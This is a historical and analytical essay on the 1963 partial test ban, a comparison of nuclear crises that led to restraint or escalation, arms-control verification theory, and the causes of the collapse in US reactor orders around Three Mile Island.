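- better means of monitoring other countries' nuclear activities

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October. Seaborg thought the safeguards came at "a very heavy price" to the cause of disarmament. The third safeguard alone kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total. In August, the month the treaty was signed, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had started preparing more powerful underground tests.

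The treaty did end atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Burr and Montford call this a significant success for public health. France and China refused to sign and saw the treaty as hypocrisy by countries that had already finished the tests they needed. France carried out about 50 atmospheric tests, most of them after 1963, and China carried out 23 between 1964 and 1980. Together, these were far fewer than the three signatories carried out between 1953 and 1958 alone. The treaty now has 124 parties and has made atmospheric testing unacceptable almost everywhere, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

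Testing continued after the treaty, and the pace increased. The United States had carried out about 330 tests of all kinds before the treaty, and the Soviet Union about 220. Afterward the United States carried out more than 700 and the Soviet Union almost 500, nearly all of them designed to keep the radioactivity underground.

Both countries used these tests to develop new kinds of weapon. According to a critical essay in The New York Review of Books, engineers learned to do underground almost everything that scientists had once thought possible only in the atmosphere. They used the tests to perfect missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target, and missiles meant to shoot down other missiles. The essay calls the treaty, the peace movement's greatest apparent triumph, "a bonanza for the military". McNamara had expected the treaty to favour the United States, and told Adenauer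 that it would leave the Americans with nuclear technology the Soviets could never match.

Blaming the treaty for all of this would be unfair. Both governments were already testing heavily, and without a treaty they would probably have developed similar weapons while also spreading fallout. The stronger criticism is that the partial ban removed much of the public pressure for a complete one by stopping the tests that people could see and feared most. The pressure did fade, but the dispute over inspections had blocked a complete ban even at the height of the protests.

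The treaty also did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, one of Kennedy's main aims. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Kennedy had hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the United States might give France help that would make atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle would not accept help with conditions attached. Some of Kennedy's advisers had recognised that a new nuclear power could develop its weapons through underground tests, but still thought a partial ban was worth trying. A 1968 treaty dealt directly with the spread of nuclear weapons.

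Governments did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. By 1996, monitoring had improved enough to detect, with high probability, an explosion of more than one kiloton in any environment, including underground. Republicans in the US Senate still blocked the treaty, and one objection was that nobody could verify it.

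## When nuclear crises led to restraint and when to escalation

The Cuban crisis alone cannot show when a fright leads governments to limit their weapons and when it leads them to build more, so this section compares eight episodes between 1949 and 2025 that turned out differently. Three led mainly to more weapons, four led to some kind of restraint, and the long confrontation between India and Pakistan has led to both. Because the episodes were chosen for their different outcomes, they can suggest what goes with each outcome but not how often each one happens. A few are crises only in a loose sense. The first Soviet bomb was a shock without a confrontation, and the bomber crashes of the 1960s were accidents.

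### The first Soviet bomb and the Berlin crisis

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. A committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against it. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to promise not to build one either. They thought such a promise could work without inspectors, because instruments could probably detect a test from far away.

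President Truman approved development of the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that took about seven minutes. He had asked whether the Soviets could build one, and his advisers said yes. The United States never offered the Soviets the mutual pledge not to develop the bomb that Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had proposed. The offer might have failed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness.

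The Berlin crisis of 1961 frightened both sides and helped end the informal halt in nuclear testing. In July Kennedy asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra military spending. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city for most of a day before both withdrew.

Some of that year's build-up had causes other than Berlin. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972), Kennedy had already tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. He did so because he feared the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. His administration kept the programme as a hedge even after this "missile gap" turned out not to exist.

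Berlin also helped cause the next crisis. That October a senior American official announced that the United States was well ahead, partly to discourage Khrushchev from pressing further over Berlin. The Soviet defence minister accused the United States of preparing a surprise attack. Kahan and Long argue that by mid-1962 Soviet leaders badly wanted to restore the balance, but Khrushchev did not want to pay for a large force of intercontinental missiles. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba were a quick and cheap substitute. Garthoff (1988) reports in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Soviet officials later admitted privately that this had been the main purpose.

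### The Soviet build-up after Cuba

After withdrawing the missiles in Cuba that had served as a substitute for intercontinental missiles, the Soviet Union built up its intercontinental force. In October 1963 American intelligence agencies estimated that it had 105 to 120 intercontinental missile launchers ready for use. By 1972 it had about 1,500, more than the United States had.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, blamed the Cuban missile crisis for the Soviet missile buildup. In his memoir, excerpted in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, he recalls that whenever anyone objected to the cost of the missiles, someone would ask, "Remember Cuba?" A usually calm deputy foreign minister declared that the country would never again tolerate such humiliation.

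Documents from the time support him on the dates. In April 1963 a State Department intelligence memorandum, Hughes's *Signs of Kremlin Decision To Improve Its Strategic Posture*, reported several signs that Moscow had decided to spend much more on strategic weapons. Khrushchev had stressed the military's needs in a speech in February. In March the government had reorganised defence production and made the head of its missile forces chief of the general staff. According to Military Review's *UR-100*, officials were also circulating a draft decision that month on the UR-100, a light missile that became the most numerous in the Soviet force.

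But the build-up had begun before the crisis. The American *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963 listed 18 Soviet complexes for intercontinental missiles, all started before December 1961. It described 1962 as a year of reappraisal in the missile programme, but attributed that year's interruption mainly to technical problems. Development of the heavy R-36 missile began in April 1962. Shevchenko himself says that the Soviet military had always wanted a long programme to match the United States, and that Khrushchev had resisted because he also wanted to spend money on consumers.

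The crisis therefore probably helped the missile programme in roughly the same way as it helped the hotline, by weakening the main objection to a proposal that already had powerful supporters. Kingdon's concept of a policy window applies to weapons programmes as well as to arms limits.

Some Americans also concluded that strength had worked. A U.S. Navy history attributes the peaceful end of the crisis to the success of American programmes to build a superior nuclear force. If that is right, it makes sense after a crisis for the winner to try to stay ahead and the loser to try to catch up.

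### Latin America, the bombers and the 1971 agreement

Latin American countries drew a different lesson, since a war they had not started could have destroyed them. Brazil had proposed a nuclear-free Latin America at the United Nations in September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, and submitted a draft resolution during it. In April 1963 five presidents endorsed the idea. A commission under the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles then negotiated the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from the region and requires members to accept IAEA inspections.

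The treaty was easier to agree on than a limit on the superpowers' missiles, because no country in the region had a bomb to give up. The countries where it mattered most were slow to join fully. Argentina and Brazil, which had ambitious nuclear programmes, did so only in 1994. Cuba joined in 2002, forty years after the crisis.

Two crashes led the United States to stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. During the 1960s it always had some B-52s in the air carrying hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers. In January 1966 one of them collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. In January 1968 a second B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland,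 causing similar contamination. The United States ended the armed flights almost immediately.

The flights had continued and increased after an earlier crash, in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. The crashes at Palomares and Thule embarrassed the United States in front of two allies and gave it an occasion to end the flights. But by 1968 the patrols were also much less valuable, because the United States had about a thousand land-based missiles and a fleet of missile submarines, which could survive a surprise attack without being in the air. McNamara had already tried to cancel the flights in 1966 to save money, but the military had persuaded him to accept a smaller number.

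Fear of accidents also led the United States and the Soviet Union to sign an agreement on 30 September 1971. They promised to guard their nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell each other at once about unidentified objects on their warning radars or any unexplained incident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Each would also give notice before launching a missile beyond its own territory towards the other. No single crisis prompted the agreement. Negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) separated it from much harder talks on the number of missiles and finished it early, as their predecessors had done with the hotline.

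### The war scare of 1983 and the missile treaty of 1987

In 1983 US-Soviet relations were worse than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, so he did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its forces practised preparing a nuclear attack and loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. According to Brookings, the Soviet Union prepared aircraft with real warheads. An American general, Leonard Perroots, guessed what was happening and advised against raising the alert level in response.

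Four years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some people think the scare led directly to the treaty. In November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a much friendlier speech.

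There are good reasons to doubt that the 1983 war scare led to the 1987 INF Treaty. Reagan had already proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981. Two weeks after Able Archer, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks because the United States had begun to deploy new missiles in Europe. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader during the scare, was seriously ill and died in February 1984. Gorbachev, who signed the treaty, took office in March 1985. Petrov's false alarm became public only in the 1990s, so it can't have frightened voters in the 1980s. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack, although a presidential advisory board sharply criticised that conclusion in 1990.

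The scare may have made Reagan more eager to talk, but Gorbachev had more to do with the timing of the treaty. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. That fits Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 better than the scare in 1983.

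### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought in Kargil a year later. Cohen thinks their confrontation of 2001–02 frightened Musharraf into moderation. Afterwards, the two countries agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir in 2003. In 2005 they agreed to notify each other before ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to tell each other about nuclear accidents.

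The confrontation also prompted plans for a faster war. The Indian army had taken about three weeks to mobilise, which gave Pakistan and foreign governments time to intervene. In 2004 the army presented a doctrine called Cold Start for attacking within days. Pakistan later developed a short-range nuclear missile to use against such an attack. Each country had a few dozen nuclear weapons in 2002 and about 170 or 180 by 2025.

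India and Pakistan have gone further in each later crisis. In 1999 India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. In 2016, after militants attacked an Indian army base, it sent soldiers across the line. In 2019, after a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, it bombed a target in Pakistan proper. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, it fired missiles at sites across Pakistan, including in Punjab province. Over four days the two countries attacked each other's air bases with drones and missiles.

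The fighting stopped on 10 May after the two armies' directors of operations spoke on their hotline, so a measure of restraint left over from earlier crises helped to end this one. But both governments may also have learned from each crisis that ended without nuclear war that they could risk a little more in the next, which is the opposite of what Cohen's theory predicts.

### What distinguishes the cases

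| Case | Shared fear | Who was blamed | Solution ready | Compliance checkable | Leaders and institutions able to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Escalation** | | | | | |
| First Soviet bomb, 1949 | No, mainly American | The rival | Only a sketch | Tests, probably | Yes |
| Berlin, 1961 | Yes | The rival | Yes, for tests | Tests in the air only | Yes |
| Soviet build-up after 1962 | Yes | The rival, and Soviet weakness | Not for missiles | Not yet | Both leaders gone within two years |
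| **Restraint** | | | | | |
| Latin American treaty, 1967 | Yes | The superpowers | Yes | Yes, by the IAEA | Yes |
| End of bomber alerts, 1968 | United States and allies | The flights themselves | Yes, missiles | No need | Yes |
| Accident measures, 1971 | Yes | Machines and mistakes | Yes | Barely needed | Yes |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Disputed | The rival | Yes, since 1981 | Only after a new design | Yes, with a new Soviet leader |
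| **Mixed** | | | | | |
| India and Pakistan, 1999–2025 | Strongest in 2002 | The rival | For small steps | For small steps | Yes |

What people blamed for a crisis is a better guide to whether it led to restraint or escalation than shared fear, since both sides were frightened over Berlin and Cuba. People who blamed an accident, a machine or an outside power could accept a limit without seeming to give in to an enemy, while those who blamed the rival usually wanted more weapons. Blaming the rival made restraint harder but did not rule it out, as the 1987 INF Treaty shows.

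A ready solution helped in every case of restraint, but solutions were also available in two cases of escalation. Fermi and Rabi had proposed one in 1949, and the West had offered a partial test ban in 1961. The clearest difference is that in cases of restraint, each side either could be sure the other was complying or did not need to be. The United States could ground its own bombers whether or not the Soviet Union did the same, but a limit on missile numbers was worthless to either superpower unless it could count the other's missiles.

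### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a theory of this problem. Two rivals who both build weapons often end up in much the same position as before, only poorer, so both would gain from an agreement not to build. The usual explanation for why such agreements are rare is that each side fears the other will cheat. But a country can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating explains the lack of agreements only if something gives countries a reason to refuse inspection.

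The drawback, Coe and Vaynman argue, is that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there will be no agreement, even though both sides would be better off with one.

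Their condition for deterring secret cheating, leaving out the discount for future years, is roughly:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the agreement ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × gain from the new weapon − cost of building it

Suppose that a secret programme has a 10% chance of producing a weapon in a given year, that the weapon would be worth 200 units to the cheater, and that the year's work costs 2 units. The right-hand side is then 18. If the agreement is worth 50 units, the chance that cheating is discovered must be at least 36%. Producing a weapon would expose the cheating, which accounts for 10 percentage points. To provide the other 26, inspectors need about a 29% chance of catching a programme that has not yet produced a weapon.

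If any inspections with more than a 20% chance of catching it would also expose the country to attack, no agreement is possible. If someone designs inspections that stay safe up to a 40% chance, any level between 29% and 40% will work, and an agreement becomes possible without either side becoming more trusting or more frightened.

Coe and Vaynman think the INF Treaty came about this way. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but not smaller ones on trucks that moved at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving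 it was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

Two earlier arms negotiations also succeeded where countries could check compliance without inspectors. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces but didn't reach an agreement. By 1972 their satellites were good enough to count each other's silos, and they signed the first SALT agreement. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see in a shipyard, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

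The worst failure they describe was in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam personally, so any inspection thorough enough to clear him would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

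The theory explains much about which weapons states limit, but less about when they start trying. Coe and Vaynman account for the INF Treaty without mentioning the 1983 scare. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before enforcement details matter. Wanting an agreement may also lead a government to accept inspections. The Soviet leadership judged inspections less dangerous at a time when it had begun to want an agreement, which gave it a reason to find them tolerable.

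### Restraint and build-up from the same crisis

The Cuban crisis appears in this comparison as a cause of both escalation and the Latin American treaty, and it also contributed to the agreements of 1963. The confrontation of 2001–02 had similarly mixed results in South Asia. People can therefore usually support the answer they want about whether a crisis "led to restraint" by choosing which outcomes to count.

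Coe and Vaynman's theory helps to explain why the Cuban missile crisis led to both restraint and escalation. After the crisis, both superpowers wanted to reduce the danger of war without becoming weaker. They agreed to a hotline, which needed no checking, and gave up nuclear tests that the other side could detect from a distance. They kept building missiles and testing underground because they could not check limits on either without inspectors.

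The first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains that a large increase in Soviet warheads then came from missiles that each carried several. The United States had begun deploying such missiles first. Limiting one kind of weapon can shift an arms race to another, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

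### Crises that nobody was left to study

In every case in the table, governments were still able to act after the crisis, which may be why the last column explains so little. If a crisis had destroyed Washington and Moscow, there would have been no treaty, and perhaps no historians would have survived to record that. This survivorship bias, which also weakens Cohen's evidence, distorts the record in two ways.

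It makes crises look safer than they may have been. If there have been ten serious nuclear crises, the chance of surviving all of them depends on the risk in each:

| Risk of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance of surviving ten |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |

A world that has survived ten crises could easily be in any of these rows. Details such as Petrov's decision are better evidence than survival alone, and they suggest that the risk was not tiny. But they aren't enough to calculate the risk, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

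The bias also makes fear seem to lead to caution more often than it does. In a hypothetical 100 crises that badly frighten leaders, suppose 60 lead to more caution, 20 lead to more weapons, and 20 lead to first strikes that destroy the societies that would have kept the records. Historians would find only 80 crises, and fear would appear to have led to caution in 75% of them, when the true figure is 60%.

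The example is exaggerated, since a small nuclear war would leave many survivors who could write about it. No such war has happened since 1945, which is some evidence that frightened leaders usually hold back. It is much weaker evidence about the largest crises, in which escalation would have been hardest to stop.

Leaders who learn from a crisis may not stay in power for long, even if it ends without war. Kennedy died thirteen months after the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev was removed in October 1964, and his colleagues cited the crisis as an example of his "harebrained scheming", according to an account on Weapons and Warfare. It was one complaint among several, but it shows a problem with relying on frightened leaders, because a leader who backs down may look defeated at home and lose power to rivals who wanted a harder line. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just enough time in 1963 to turn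 their caution into agreements that did not depend on them.

### How long the restraint lasted

| Restraint | Since | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear-free Latin America | 1967 | All 33 countries of the region belong |
| No armed airborne alert | 1968 | The United States has not resumed the flights |
| Accident-measures agreement | 1971 | No end date |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
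| End of American nuclear test explosions | 1992 | Still holds, but under threat |
| New START | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

The measures that have lasted longest required the least of the nuclear powers. Limits on the weapons that the United States and Russia valued most have largely ended. The United States left the INF Treaty and, in 2020, the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military forces (HCSS, 2024). Russia suspended its participation in New START verification in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

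New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. President Putin offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. At the time, there was reportedly an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). After six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not talking about the subject at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

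People who distrust arms control see this as what usually happens. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States does sometimes respond, and it gave a Russian violation as its reason for leaving the INF Treaty. It now wants any new agreement to include China, which refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

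Restraint on nuclear testing has largely held, though it is less secure than it was. No country except North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. In October 2025, Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that a different department is responsible for nuclear tests, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. As of October 2026, the United States had neither withdrawn the threat nor carried it out.

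The dispute is again about verification. The United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret nuclear tests, including a Chinese one at Lop Nur in June 2020. Both deny it, and seismic data from that day are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A country can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American scientists recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise this. Once in force, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but nine more countries, including the United States and China, must ratify it first.

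On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the same words in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

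## Did Three Mile Island and Chernobyl stop reactor building?

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, and none of them needed a rival's consent to stop. The accident therefore can't explain the collapse in orders, though it probably made some half-built reactors more expensive and may have discouraged utilities from ordering again later. Chernobyl affected more countries, but very unevenly. Italy gave up nuclear power, while France, Japan and South Korea kept building reactors.

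### The American record

American utilities ordered 7 nuclear reactors in 1965 and 42 in 1973, the peak year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Orders fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. Utilities ordered two reactors in 1978 and then none for at least 25 years.

| Years | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Reactors in service at end |
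| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1965–69 | 81 | 0 | 50 | 9 | 17 |
| 1970–74 | 143 | 16 | 59 | 41 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 2 | 10 | 78 |
| 1983–90 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 39 | 112 |
| 1991–96 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 109 |

From 1975 to 1978, utilities cancelled almost three times as many reactors as they ordered. Yet the number in service kept growing until 1990, because utilities were still finishing reactors ordered during the boom. Nuclear output more than doubled between 1978 and 1990.

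Which accident seems responsible depends on the measure. Orders are the best guide to when utilities lost interest, and they collapsed four years before Three Mile Island. Construction permits and the number of reactors in service mostly show what became of earlier decisions. Permits came some years after an order. They fell from 13 in 1978 to 2 in 1979 and then to none, which seems to point to Three Mile Island as the cause. The number of reactors in service stopped growing four years after Chernobyl.

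Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, two energy researchers, made the argument from timing in a 2013 article, also titled *Three Mile Island*. They found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The government figures give a similar split:

cancelled before 1979: 53 ÷ 124 = 43%

cancelled in 1979 or later: 71 ÷ 124 = 57%

This split does not measure how many cancellations the accident caused. A utility that cancelled a reactor in 1982 may have done so because it had stopped expecting to need the electricity in 1977. The split could also hide an effect of the accident, because utilities had fewer unfinished reactors left to cancel each year. Dividing the cancellations by the number of unfinished reactors allows for this:

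| Years | Unfinished reactors at start of year (average) | Cancellations per year | Share cancelled per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975–77 | 157 | 8 | 5% |
| 1978 | 140 | 13 | 9% |
| 1979 | 125 | 6 | 5% |
| 1980–82 | 103 | 14 | 14% |

The cancellation rate rose after the accident, but only after a year in which utilities cancelled fewer reactors than in 1978. If the rate had stayed at its 1975–78 average of about 6%, utilities would have cancelled roughly 27 reactors from 1979 to 1982. They cancelled 48, so the accident could account for about 21. If the rate had stayed at its 1978 level, they would have cancelled about 40, so the accident could account for only about 8. Both estimates include the effects of everything else that went wrong for utilities in those four years, such as very high interest rates, and exclude any effect of the accident after 1982.

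The later cancellations were also more costly. Before 1980 utilities cancelled only reactors they had not started building, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Of the 40 they cancelled from 1980 to 1982, 18 were under construction. New safety rules could have led to these cancellations by making half-built plants more expensive to finish. But utilities were also running out of unstarted reactors to cancel, since nobody was ordering new ones.

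### Why utilities stopped ordering

In the early 1970s most American utilities expected peak demand for electricity to grow by 7% a year or more, which meant doubling their generating capacity in about ten years. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 then raised energy prices and slowed the economy, and people used less electricity than the utilities had expected. In 1972 utilities in the east central states forecast growth of 8.1% a year. By 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, they had cut the forecast to 4.4%, and by 1981 to 3.0%.

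Over ten years, growth of 8.1% more than doubles demand, while growth of 4.4% raises it by about half. A reactor took so long to build that a utility had to commit itself many years before it knew whether it would need the power. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest moment. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984, according to Koomey and Hultman's earlier post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*

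Utilities reacted quickly, postponing about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* recounts. A spokesman for the nuclear industry's trade association later said that utilities "suddenly found that they were overcommitted".

Private utilities were also short of money. In 1965 they raised about 30% of the capital they needed from outside investors, and by 1980 that share had risen to 53%. Their share prices had fallen below the book value of their assets, so selling new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was especially hard on companies that had to borrow for a decade before a new reactor produced any electricity to sell. But cheap capital would not have saved every reactor. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally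 owned utility, could raise money easily, but in the early 1980s it could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors because it would not need them for many years.

For the 1983 study, researchers looked up the reasons for all 100 cancellations from 1972 to 1982 or asked the utilities for them. Most cancellations had more than one cause. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of them, and financing problems to 44. Utilities cited changing or uncertain regulation in 37 cases, never as the only reason, and said in 18 that another source of power had become cheaper. States refused permission for six reactors.

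Utilities had an interest in blaming the economy or the regulator for their own bad planning, and the study warns that citing a reason does not prove it was the real one. The timing of the answers is more informative. Utilities cited each reason about as often late in the period as early on, except for the cost advantage of other fuels, which they mentioned more in later years. If Three Mile Island had changed why they gave up on reactors, they should have complained about regulation more often after 1979. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also listed slower demand first among five causes and doubts about nuclear power fourth, though it did not say the list was a ranking.

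Slow demand can't fully explain the cancellations either. Over the same eleven years, utilities cancelled only 39 plants that would have burned coal, oil or gas, which together had about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Reactor projects were riskier to continue because they took longer to build, cost more, and nobody could predict their final price. Safety rules caused part of that uncertainty, and many of those rules predated the accident.

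Until the early 1970s, utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress ran nuclear policy largely among themselves. New campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke up this arrangement, and *Uranium Triangle* (2022) credits them with forcing a new approach to regulation in the 1970s. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1976 California banned new reactors until there was a solution for nuclear waste.

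Local politics also affected costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that reactors cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Environmental campaigners at the time often preferred coal. This is a correlation, and such states may also have had higher wages or more difficult sites. However, those would probably have made coal plants more expensive too.

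Fear of reactors therefore probably contributed to the American halt, but much of that fear came before Three Mile Island. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 had already damaged the industry's reputation. The claim that regulators stifled nuclear power could be partly right even if the 1979 accident made little difference.

A 1978 law made it harder for reactor orders to recover. It opened the market to independent power producers, and over time the risk of a plant running over budget shifted from utilities' customers to investors. Few investors wanted to take that risk with a reactor.

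### What made reactors so expensive

The best argument that Three Mile Island stopped reactor building concerns the reactors under construction at the time. The NRC issued no operating licences for ten months after the accident, and then refused to license a plant until its emergency evacuation plans were finished. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, points out that after the accident delays grew sharply and costs soared for the plants under construction, about a third of the American fleet. It concludes that the United States stopped building reactors as a result.

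Koomey and Hultman accept part of the Breakthrough Institute's argument. The fastest builders took about five years to complete reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, but considerably longer for those begun in 1973 and 1974. By 1979, these later reactors were probably complete enough that changing them to meet new rules was difficult. But a utility with too much capacity also had a good reason to build slowly, and construction costs were already rising quickly before the accident. The argument therefore better explains why some reactors became so expensive than why utilities had stopped ordering new ones four years before the accident.

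Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go further and argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. Their baseline is the goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. Utilities had ordered only 259 before the accident and had already cancelled 53 of them, so that goal is a poor guide to what would have happened without the accident. The fleet also grew by more than half afterward.

Comparing countries helps to show whether costs rose because of conditions in the United States or because of the technology itself. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. They found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some. They concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

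South Korea was the most striking case, as its costs fell continuously. In its summary of the study, the Breakthrough Institute suggests that this happened because the country began by importing large, proven foreign reactors and because a single company owned, designed and built all of its plants. American utilities, by contrast, often began construction with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

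Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if a plant were built in one night. This leaves out much of the cost of delay. If a utility spends the same amount at the end of each year of construction and pays 10% interest until the plant opens, interest adds about 29% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build, and about 78% to one with the same overnight cost that takes twelve.

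The objection weakens the claim that reactors did not become much more expensive outside the United States. It also means that overnight costs understate any harm from the NRC's delays after Three Mile Island, which slightly strengthens the case that the accident was to blame. Koomey and colleagues (2017) also object that the study includes early demonstration reactors. An expensive prototype at the start of a series can make costs appear to fall even if commercial reactors became no cheaper.

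France, West Germany and Britain all had rising costs and delays without an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, so costs can rise without one. Everyone in this dispute agrees that American costs rose unusually fast, but the American industry was unusual in more than one way. Many separate utilities each built their own version of a plant, and the United States was the only one of the seven countries to have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island during those years.

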